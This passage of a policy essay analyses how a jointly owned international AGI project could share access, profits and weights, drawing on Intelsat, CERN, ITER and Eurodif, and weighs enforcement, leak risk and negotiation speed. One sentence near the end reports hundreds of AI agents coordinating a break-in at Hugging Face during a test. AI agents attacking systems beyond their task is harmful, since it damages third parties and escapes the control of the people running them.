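Chips are the strongest of these while the project still needs to grow. But a host planning to break the agreement would do best to wait until it had received a large delivery. The allies could guard against this by delivering chips in smaller batches and keeping few spares in the host's territory, though this would slow progress.

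An embargo also needs agreement among the countries that supply the chip industry. The Dutch government could block exports of new ASML machines, but TSMC's chips come from Taiwan, which would not be a founding member and relies on the United States for its defence. If Taiwan kept delivering, an embargo by the founders would do little for years. The allies could prepare by writing into the treaty that any seizure of project property automatically suspends exports to the host. Governments could still ignore that clause, but each would have to break the law openly.

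A working AGI might free the host from these dependencies by replacing foreign researchers, helping to design chips and equipment, and generating enough income at home to make up for lost exports. New factories would still take time to build, so the host might need foreign chips and equipment even after it no longer needed foreign experts. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage, and none of the measures above would clearly make that possible.

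The allies' best chance would come earlier, while the host still needed deliveries and its AI could not yet replace them. They would have to recognise a breach then and be willing to act on it, even if the host offered a plausible excuse, such as a security emergency, and promised to restore their access soon.

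## Who may use the models, and on what terms?

How much a cut-off would hurt an ally depends on what kind of access it had before. A joint project can offer four kinds.

The simplest form of access is using a model as a service on the project's own machines. This can make a country's hospitals and companies more productive, but it doesn't make the country more independent, because whoever runs the service can change the terms or cut off access.

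A country with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can keep running the model whatever the other members decide. It stays independent until the model is out of date, and then needs either the weights of a newer model or the ability to build one.

That ability comes from technical knowledge of how the project prepared its data, trained the model and fixed what went wrong. Turning this knowledge into a working model takes years and requires chips and skilled staff, but nobody can take the knowledge back.

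The last kind is a share of the profits. This money would make recipients independent of the project only if someone else sold a comparable model, and nobody would if the project had a monopoly on AGI.

A project can offer use of a model without sharing its weights or training methods, because people can query a model without seeing its weights, and can have the weights without learning how engineers trained them. But a country with the weights can set up its own service and sell it to others, so a project that shares weights also gives up some of its profits.

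### What earlier projects gave their members

| Project | Service | Possession | Technical knowledge | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Satellite circuits, for a charge | Own ground stations, but no satellite | Free, for work on the joint system only | By investment |
| CERN | Experiments on its machines | None | Published for everyone | None |
| ITER | Shared experiments, once the reactor runs | None; the reactor stays in France | Free licences for public fusion research | None |
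| Airbus Industrie | Planes for any airline that paid | Each partner kept its factories | Each partner knew its own part best | By shareholding |

Intelsat separated access to its satellites from the profits. Under the 1964 agreements in the UK Foreign Office text, everyone paid a charge per unit of satellite capacity. Part of the charge covered operating costs, and the rest went to the members in proportion to their investment, to repay their capital with a return. A country with 2% of the investment received 2% of the members' portion, even if it made hardly any calls. The committee also had to give each approved ground station, as far as feasible, all the capacity its users requested.

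Members and their companies could use the technical data and inventions from Intelsat's contracts for free, but only to make or use equipment for Intelsat's own system. A French company could learn to build Intelsat satellites this way, but could not use the same inventions for free in a rival European satellite. COMSAT only had to use its "best efforts" to obtain the data for the allies from contracts it had signed before they joined.

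Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1971 (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) required the same rates for all users of each type of service. This rule proved valuable for poor countries because, according to Forethought, when competition later forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. The rule was also one reason rich countries stopped supporting the organisation.

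CERN has to share its results openly, so outsiders learn as much as members do. In 1993 it put the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented, into the public domain. Anyone could build on it, and the largest companies that did so were American. Sharing the results openly spread knowledge very well, but the European governments that had paid for the work got no special share of the profits.

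ITER's members build most of the reactor's parts themselves, so without a sharing rule each would learn mainly about the parts it built. The ITER treaty therefore requires members to license anything they invent during the work to the others, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. The free licence doesn't cover commercial power stations.

The Airbus partners had no comparable duty to pool everything. Each specialised in part of the plane, so they depended on one another, which helped hold the consortium together. An AI model is harder to divide, since anyone with the finished weights has the whole model.

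### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

The plan that MacAskill published through Forethought has five levels of access.

| Participant | Use of the models | Weights | Profits | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | May buy use of models the project opens | Part of an encrypted copy | By investment | May buy |
| Other member countries | Same as founders | None | By investment | May buy |
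| Companies with equity | Not specified | None | By investment | Not specified |
| Non-members in good standing | May buy restricted use | None | A share of 10% | Not promised |
| Excluded countries | None | None | None | None |

Countries in good standing also get the right to trade in products made with AI, a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.

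The draft treaty doesn't guarantee any country, even a founder, the use of a model. Members may buy access to models that the project has chosen to open, but opening one is a major decision, which the United States could block. Britain might therefore own part of the world's most capable AI without having any right to use it, while the project's staff used it every day for research. A clause like Intelsat's duty to meet requests for capacity would fix this. The plan's summary also promises "cheap" access to countries in good standing, but the draft treaty omits the word "cheap".

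The draft is stricter about sharing technical knowledge than the 1964 agreements. The organisation would own all the intellectual property, and no clause lets members use it. That protects the project's secrets, but the allies would finish the interim period knowing little more about building AGI than when they joined, unless their engineers had worked on the project.

The draft also lists buying frontier chips among the benefits of membership, and defines them as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, or better. If countries in good standing can't buy such chips, they will gradually lose the means to run any advanced model themselves, including those that companies publish freely.

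### What a tenth of the equity would bring

The plan reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing. Half of this is divided equally between countries and half by population:

country's share = 5% ÷ number of countries + 5% × (its population ÷ population of all of them)

Suppose the project makes a profit of $1 trillion a year and all 184 UN members other than the nine founders qualify. Those 184 countries have about 7.5 billion people in total. Iceland has about 400,000 and India about 1.46 billion.

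| | Equal part | Population part | Total | Profit per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.0272% | 0.0003% | 0.027% | $270 million | $690 |
| India | 0.027% | 0.973% | 1.0% | $10 billion | $7 |

An Icelander would get about 100 times as much as an Indian. The United States, with 52%, would receive $520 billion, or roughly $1,500 per American. It would have paid for its equity, whereas Iceland and India would receive theirs for following the rules.

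This is a generous offer for Iceland, which was never going to build a frontier model. India would have to give up training its own frontier models in return for $7 a person, so it would probably care much more about cheap and reliable use of the project's models. The two benefits conflict because charging less for the models would reduce the project's profits.

The formula also gives countries a reason to want one another excluded. If China lost its good standing and the 10% stayed fixed, India's share would rise from 1.0% to about 1.2%, or roughly $2.3 billion more a year. Leaving an excluded country's share unpaid, or holding it until the country returned, would remove that incentive.

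### Access in the two plans without the United States and China

Petropoulos and colleagues would make access depend on how dangerous a model is. Their European laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. If a model was too risky to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified companies in return for help funding its programmes. It would run the service itself for models that raised extreme security concerns.

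Access would also depend on who applied. Partial members could use only models run in the cloud. A company from a full member could still be refused if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government, and a university outside the membership could join particular programmes under strict security.

The 2025 blueprint by Popa-Fabre and colleagues is less specific and lets the founding members decide the form of access. If they chose licensing, all members might hold the same licence, or each might receive rights in proportion to its contribution. Equal licences would suit small members, while proportional rights would give large members more reason to contribute.

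The blueprint goes further than MacAskill's plan on the other kinds of access. It would guarantee members' companies cheap use of the models and regularly share research findings among members. Popa-Fabre and colleagues point out that leading AI developers protect their methods mainly through secrecy rather than patents. This makes sharing harder to limit than it was for Intelsat. A patent is public, so its owner can license it for one purpose and sue anyone who uses it for another. An engineer who has learned a secret training method can use it anywhere, and the partnership might never find out.

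Both plans offer more independence than Intelsat for AGI does, as long as the models are fairly safe. But under the European plan, companies and partial members would lose access to the weights just as the models became powerful enough for a cut-off to be seriously damaging.

### How Iran paid for uranium it never received

Eurodif was founded in 1973 to run a plant in France that enriched uranium for power stations. The other partners helped pay for the plant and could buy the uranium, but only France had the technology. In 1974 Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake (Nephew and Clawson 2025, *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*). According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah then lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the uranium, and in 1977 Iran paid another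 $180 million for future enrichment.

Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, and accounts differ on who was to blame. Iranian officials blame American pressure on France. The Stimson Center writes that the Europeans reneged after the 1979 revolution. But according to Arms Control Today, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. By the time the two sides settled their legal dispute at the end of 1991, Iran now wanted the uranium, but France refused on the grounds that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was therefore largely responsible for the first decade without fuel, and France for the years after that.

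The settlement gave Iran $1.6 billion, covering the loan and interest. Iran also kept its indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, which it held through a 40% share of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Under the 1991 agreements, Iran had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium" (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007). The stake still earned dividends, but by 2007 France was blocking them under UN sanctions.

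Iran legally owned a tenth of the plant throughout, but its legal claims recovered only its money, with interest, and no uranium. A member that held shares in an AI project but had no copy of the model weights would be in a similar position. It would be worse off in one respect, because it could immediately lose access to a model running in another country, whereas a reactor can run for a year or more on fuel already delivered.

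Iran is an extreme case, since few buyers go through a revolution and then come under sanctions, and Eurodif did supply its other partners. Eurodif's record suggests that paid-for access works while countries are on good terms but fails after a serious dispute, when a country most needs the guarantee.

Arms Control Today notes that the partners' ignorance of the technology could also make it hard for them to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in new methods. Members of an AI project who had votes but no technical knowledge would have the same difficulty judging a proposal to train a larger model.

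Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up in 1971, treated its partners more equally. But A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, used them for Pakistan's bomb and later passed them to Iran and Libya. Nephew and Clawson observe that Eurodif created no such risk. Keeping the technology in one country protected it from theft but left the other partners dependent on that country.

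As a compromise, Urenco runs a plant in the United States without giving the Americans access to the technology inside. An AI project could similarly place locked copies of a model in its members' data centres. Members could then keep using the model if a cable were cut or foreign servers were busy, but the project could still stop them by withholding the key.

### Military and intelligence work

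CERN does no military work, and ITER's members may use its technology only for peaceful purposes. The 1971 Intelsat agreement, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, barred military use of specialised services, such as satellite navigation, but not of ordinary telephone calls and leased circuits. It also left members free to run separate satellites for national security.

A separate military system wouldn't work under Intelsat for AGI, because it would require a large training run outside the project, which the project is meant to prevent. Members would have to use the shared models for defence, get permission to train their own, or do without.

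The draft treaty doesn't prohibit military use. It promises that nobody will use the project's AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home, but lists this among the benefits that excluded countries don't receive. Read literally, the treaty would let members use AGI against those countries. The promise is also vague about spying. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that international law had no specific rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations that fall short of unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. A British agency could therefore use the project's model to break into a foreign ministry's computers and still maintain that it had kept the promise.

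The partnership that Popa-Fabre and colleagues propose is partly a way to strengthen its members' armed forces, which would affect the kind of access members demanded. An intelligence agency won't send its secrets to a server that foreigners run. So if the project allows military work through a shared service, the country that runs the servers gets most of the benefit, and the others will ask for the model weights. If they get the weights, nobody can check how they use them.

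A ban would be easiest to enforce if the models were offered as a service, because the operator could see the requests. But many requests have both defensive and offensive uses. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair it has also found a way to attack every hospital with the same software. The members could allow those responsible for a system to do defensive work on it, and have a team from several countries run the most sensitive searches for flaws and send the results to everyone affected. Large members with strong intelligence agencies would lose the most under such a rule, and the project needs their consent.

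### Who decides that a country has lost good standing?

Under MacAskill's draft, a country keeps its good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Attacks on non-members don't affect its standing. The members decide by two thirds of the votes, and on some readings of the voting rules, the United States might hold that share alone.

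Inspectors could investigate a large data centre, but cyberattacks are much harder to attribute. Governments work through criminal groups or leave false clues, and the victim often keeps its best evidence secret. Under the draft, the victim would also be one of the judges, and the accused government would have no hearing, no appeal and no way to regain access.

Intelsat's 1971 rules had stronger safeguards. The Assembly could expel a country only after considering its reply and finding that it had committed a breach. For most breaches by a telecommunications body, the board had to give it three months to fix the problem before suspending its rights. Legal disputes could go to arbitration. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose penalties that increase in steps, ending in expulsion.

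A single penalty that removes everything is dangerous as well as harsh, because a country that has already lost its models, its profits and its trade in AI products has nothing left to lose by starting a secret training run or stealing the weights. Iran still cites Eurodif as proof that it needs its own enrichment plants. Nephew and Clawson suspect that Iran also wants to keep the option of a weapon, so the grievance may be partly an excuse, but the refusal in 1991 made that excuse more credible.

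An independent panel could review the evidence of an alleged breach in private, including secret evidence, and establish the facts. The members could then vote on the penalty. They could start by stopping profit payments and access to the newest models, while keeping services for hospitals and utilities running until any appeal was over.

### How far access can spread

Many people can use a model through a hosted service at fairly low risk, because the operator can block one laboratory without cutting off its whole country and can fix safeguards that users get around. If the model's weights leak, the operator can do neither for people running their own copies.

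The risk of a leak therefore grows with the number of copies. Suppose each country holding usable weights had an independent 2% chance of letting them leak each year. The chance of at least one leak a year would be about 17% with nine holders, 45% with 30, and 98% if all 184 countries outside the founding group had a copy. The true risk per country is unknown and surely varies, but no plausible figure would make it safe to give a dangerous model to every country.

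The project could give members some independence at less risk by offering its newest model only as a service and letting them hold the weights of an earlier one. It would share those weights once outsiders had matched the earlier model or testers had found it safe enough. A member that lost the service would then fall back to a model a year or two older instead of losing all access to the project's models.

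A neutral body could hold the weights of an older model in reserve for countries outside the project, and release them to a country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan on similar terms. That reserve didn't persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium. Fuel can also run out, whereas a country could use released weights for as long as it liked if it had the chips to run them. MacAskill's draft promises chips only to members.

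## Can a joint project be formed in time and keep pace?

Votes, keys and access rights are worth having only if the project builds a model near the frontier. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, is the least encouraging precedent. Its delays are also the best documented, so they can be examined for how many came from sharing the work.

### ITER since 1985

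Nuclear Engineering International dates the idea for ITER to 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a joint fusion experiment to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit. The partners spent much of the next twenty years designing the machine, redesigning it to cut the cost, and arguing over whether to build it in France or Japan. The United States left in 1999 and came back in 2003. The members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, 21 years after the summit. It took effect in October 2007 and construction began in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

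Europe, as the host, pays almost half of ITER's construction costs. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States split the rest equally, at about 9% each. They mostly contribute parts instead of money. Iotti (2014), then chair of the ITER Council, told Congress in *Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti* that about 80% of the American contribution consists of components and systems made in the United States. Each member has an agency that holds its money and orders parts from suppliers. A central organisation designs the machine, obtains the licences and assembles the parts.

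Members wanted this arrangement. In 2005, for example, Congress allowed the United States to join only if American factories got at least a proportionate share of the high-technology work and the country did not have to pay for cost overruns on parts made elsewhere.

ITER's schedule has changed several times. "First plasma" is when the machine first turns gas into the hot, electrically charged state in which fusion can happen. Full operation uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The dates below come from ITER's own plans and from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER schedule approved* and FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date* (2016).

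| Plan | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 2016 | – |
| 2010–11 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2012 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | Dropped; research operations start in 2034 | 2039 |

In 2011, full operation was 16 years away. In 2016 it was 19 years away, and in 2024 it was 15.

ITER's 2024 schedule revision was less severe than it looks, because the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test at less than 1% of the full current, followed by years of further assembly. Under the new plan, operation would start later but with a more complete machine. ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) puts the delay at about three years for reaching full magnetic energy and about four for deuterium-tritium operation.

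ITER's total cost is hard to determine because members receive credit for their parts in a special unit of account, whatever the parts cost them. The Congressional Research Service gives an initial estimate of $10 billion and two later increases of $5.2 billion each, or about $20 billion in total. According to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* (2014), the estimated cost of the American share rose from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion in 2014. If every member's parts were as expensive relative to its share, the whole machine would cost about $43 billion.

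The 2024 plan also raised the contributions required from the EU and its partners by about €4.2 billion and moved the end of the project from 2042 to 2059, according to an audit reported in Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

ITER has done better since. The Council said in November 2025 that the project was slightly ahead of the 2024 plan and had spent less than expected (ITER Organization, 2025). In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections, almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). All seven members, including Russia and the United States, attended the Council's June meeting and pledged further support, even after more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine (ITER Organization, *38th ITER Council*, 2026).

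### How much of the delay came from sharing?

Some of ITER's problems would have affected any builder. Iotti told Congress that commodity prices rose sharply between 2005 and 2010, and that first-of-a-kind machines almost always overrun. He pointed to the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory that had similar problems without any foreign partners. The US Government Accountability Office likewise found that cost estimates rose partly because engineers had worked out the designs in more detail (*Fusion Energy*, 2014).

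Iotti also described a problem caused by the treaty, and called it one of the most difficult, if not the most difficult. The Director-General was responsible for the whole machine but controlled neither the members' agencies nor their money. He might consider a design change essential, but the agency making the part might have no funds for it. One unhappy member could block a decision on cost or schedule and make everybody else wait. Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in 2015, said each day spent waiting for a decision cost more than $1 million, according to E&E News' *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on*.

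Delays also led to further delays through national budgets. The United States wanted to keep its yearly payments low until ITER had a credible schedule. Iotti warned that the low payments would hold up American parts, which could set the project back further.

Poor management made all this worse. A 2013 assessment called ITER's leadership "weak" and found that the central staff did not treat the agencies' success as their own, as Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported. Europe had further trouble because the EU is itself a coalition. A review for the European Parliament concluded that the agency handling Europe's share "was not fit for operation" when it became autonomous in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

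Iotti thought it virtually impossible to amend the treaty, so the members worked around it. They created a common reserve fund and a board on which the Director-General and the agency heads could make joint decisions. The US Department of Energy praised the improved management in 2016, according to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016).

ITER still fell years behind the 2016 plan. The ITER Organization blames the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems that led to repairs, and optimistic planning. A presentation by Becoulet also lists late deliveries and issues with the regulator. Switching from beryllium to tungsten for the wall facing the plasma will add about $1 billion to the cost, according to a Department of Energy briefing that the Congressional Research Service cites. A country building alone could have had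 all of these problems, but it would have found some easier to fix because it could have taken work away from a struggling supplier without taking it away from a member government.

No official review estimates how much of ITER's delay came from engineering and how much from governance. The evidence suggests that engineering and outside shocks would have made ITER late anyway, and that shared governance made it later and slowed the repairs. But disputes between governments took up much of the 21 years before the ITER agreement was signed.

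An AI project could avoid ITER's worst arrangement by collecting cash and letting its director spend it. Buying equipment would also be easier, because data centres use large numbers of identical chips that a supplier already produces. But governments like to spend money at home. Leicht expects some treasuries in a middle-power coalition to insist on local data centres, so he would add a few host countries. It may be reasonable to accept a few extra sites in return for their support, but not to give each member a veto over the design.

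### How long joint bodies take to form

| Organisation | Starting point | Agreement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | American statute, August 1962 | Signed August 1964 | 2 years |
| CERN | Public proposal, December 1949 | Ratified in 1954 | About 4½ years |
| ITER | Summit, November 1985 | Signed November 2006 | 21 years |

The starting points are not quite comparable. Intelsat's two years are counted from a US law, passed after the Americans had settled their argument about who should own the satellites. Intelsat took more than three years to form if we count from Kennedy's promise of a global system in May 1961.

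CERN's figure comes from Seifert's informal blog history, which counts the time up to full ratification, a few months before the Convention took effect. By Seifert's account, eleven countries signed a first agreement to set up a council after 26 months, and governments took another 16 months to agree on the site, the money and the Convention.

Intelsat formed quickly because one country had the technology and chose whom to invite, whereas ITER's founders included rival powers that had yet to agree on a design or a site. MacAskill's nine-member coalition would be more like Intelsat, and a worldwide project more like ITER. The EU set up EuroHPC in ten months, but it could use an existing legal form, and nobody had to give up a commercial lead.

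### Two years at the speed of AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Two years of negotiation would therefore cover

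24 months ÷ 4 months = 6 doublings, and 2⁶ = 64.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If talks began with a model at 16 hours and the trend held, then by the time ministers signed, models could do tasks that take a person about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work.

This calculation is fragile. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which implies growth of about 300 times in two years. The longer-run doubling time of seven months implies only 11 times. METR also says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the whole forecast lies above that limit. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, and somebody has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. A 64-fold longer horizon also doesn't make a model 64 times as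 useful or as dangerous.

If a joint project took four and a half years to form, as CERN did, the trend implies that the length of task a model can complete would double more than 13 times in that period. A model could then complete a task that takes a person decades. Perhaps that will happen, but a trend line a few years old is poor evidence for such an extreme result.

Even at the slowest of the three rates, if negotiators argue about a particular model or a fixed amount of computing power, their text will be out of date when they sign it. They would do better to agree on who may change the thresholds, and how fast.

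### The money

In 2024, the International Center for Future Generations proposed giving a European laboratory an estimated €30–35 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At $1.20 to the euro, the top of the laboratory's range is $42 billion, or about three weeks of the four companies' planned spending.

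Leicht calls such comparisons misleading, and he has a point, because the companies' data centres serve billions of people, while a new laboratory could use most of its chips for research. Even so, his own $500 billion project would cost roughly ten times as much per year as the European laboratory, although the two estimates come from different years and have different purposes. When the European laboratory's budget was drawn up, Europe's public supercomputers had some 32,000 AI chips in total, and Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

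Staff would be a large expense too. Leicht sets aside $65 billion for about 3,000 people. That includes $2.5 billion for perhaps seven founders and at least $10 billion to replace the company shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their American employers. A government that paid a researcher tens of millions of dollars would have to defend that pay to voters, and to professors and civil servants on ordinary salaries.

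ITER could fall behind schedule without being overtaken because nobody else was close to finishing a similar machine. That may be changing. The Congressional Research Service reports that at least 45 private companies are now working on fusion, and that 70% of those surveyed expect fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of 2035. ITER is due to begin full operation in 2039. The companies have an incentive to please investors, so their forecasts may be much too optimistic, but private firms could still answer some of the questions ITER was built to study before its members finish the publicly owned machine. A joint AI laboratory would risk being overtaken by private companies from its first day.

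### Taking over a developer or starting a laboratory

A coalition that hires or merges leading developers, as MacAskill and Brundage propose, starts at the frontier. Slow negotiations do little harm to its technical position because the companies keep building in the meantime. Its problem is that the owners, staff and home government all have to agree, and the price rises as the models improve. Anthropic's expected valuation alone is three times what Leicht would spend on a whole project.

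A coalition that starts a laboratory needs much less consent from American companies, but each month of talks leaves it further behind. Leicht thinks such a project could produce a rudimentary model within months of getting its first data centres, and might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if things went well. The two-year estimate relies on optimistic assumptions about money and political will. If negotiations took another two years, a project first discussed at the end of 2026 would, on that estimate, reach the frontier at the end of 2030.

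Buying middle powers' existing AI companies would help a little. Leicht would spend about $25 billion on the useful half of the sector, including teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere. None of these companies has a frontier model, so the coalition would gain engineers and data but still have to catch up.

A joint project would also need help from its competitors. Developers increasingly rely on AI agents to write and run code, and the best agents belong to the companies the project is trying to catch up with. According to Leicht, Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. He proposes spending about $3 billion on foreign agents in the first 18 months, which would require a company willing to sell. Hiring people from the leading companies brings in knowledge of their methods, but he expects this to work less well as the companies divide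 their secrets among smaller groups of staff.

Open models give some idea of how far behind a good follower would be. Popa-Fabre and colleagues put them three to six months or more behind in 2025, and test scores in September 2026 still showed a clear gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other leading open models it was compared with, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

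These figures probably understate how far the followers lag, because they cover only released models, and the leading developers use new models internally first. The firms behind the best open models also have years of experience, which a new laboratory would lack. Like Meta, xAI struggled to stay at the front despite enormous computing resources, and it now rents chips to Anthropic, as Leicht observes. A joint project that was six months behind the leaders in its third year would have done very well.

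### What governments and companies did in 2026

Leading developers began to say publicly that they wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

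On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same week never to "stifle" AI. Days earlier, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.

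After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it gives neither country a say in what the other builds.

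As of the end of 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed a jointly owned frontier developer. September's call for a new international institution included no request for shares in a laboratory, and the Paris declaration in December backed company projects. The planned European fund comes closest, but the EU would hold its stake in a developer as an investor.

The year's events help the case for some versions of a joint project more than others. Developers that accept resident evaluators and agree on a common pace have begun Brundage's second step, pooling safety work, though they don't call it that. If this works, it also removes one of the reasons for going further. Trump's refusal to slow down rules out a worldwide project for now. It is also a problem for MacAskill's plan, whose main benefit is the ability to pause, and it gives middle powers another reason to build for themselves.

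### Would a crisis make agreement possible?

MacAskill wants his plan ready for a sudden change in political opinion, and there are good precedents for such a change. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 without success. In the ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Fear made the governments willing to agree, and after years of talks their diplomats already knew what each side could accept. But both countries kept their own nuclear weapons and continued to build more.

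Two smaller shocks in 2026 show the same limit. Six months after the American cut-off in June, European governments had a declaration and some company projects. AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July. By the end of September there were promises of resident evaluators and a voluntary accord. Governments and companies moved faster than they had in years, but their measures did not change ownership.

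A worse crisis might push governments further, but not necessarily towards sharing. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, governments would probably want tighter control over who could use it. If China seemed about to take the lead, Washington might merge its companies into a national project. Another American cut-off would mainly help a project without the United States. Leicht thinks it might persuade Britain, Japan and South Korea to join, and he would charge latecomers more.

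Governments in a hurry also use the tools already available. Leicht says the Trump administration chose export controls in June because they were the strongest tool it could use at short notice. Anyone who wants the next emergency to lead to a joint project has to make that option available beforehand.

CERN had that kind of preparation. After Edoardo Amaldi visited American laboratories in 1946, his group in Italy studied what an accelerator would need and cost, according to Seifert. The American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the idea of a shared laboratory in 1950 because it suited American policy in Europe, and by then Amaldi had a plan and knew whom to call. Seifert describes his own account as close to propaganda and clearly admires Amaldi, but the order of events is plausible.

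Supporters of a joint AI project would first have to agree on which kind they want. Then they would need a treaty text that fills the gaps in the voting rules, a legal form, and parliamentary authority to spend the first instalment. Secure data centres take longest, so construction would have to start before a crisis, and the buildings would be useful even if the project never happened. Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, as Leicht notes, but it was one government using a familiar technology.

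Leicht also proposes that each country appoint a senior official, supported by a technical team, to deal with the project. Governments could appoint these officials and draft the legal texts now for a few million dollars, but few will commit the main funding until they are frightened.

Middle powers could do all of this on their own, but an American-led project would still depend on the president in office when the crisis came. He could give orders to American companies much faster than nine parliaments could ratify a treaty. The allies would have a few weeks to offer him something he needed, such as guaranteed deliveries of chips and chipmaking machines, and they would have to ask for their votes and keys at the same time.
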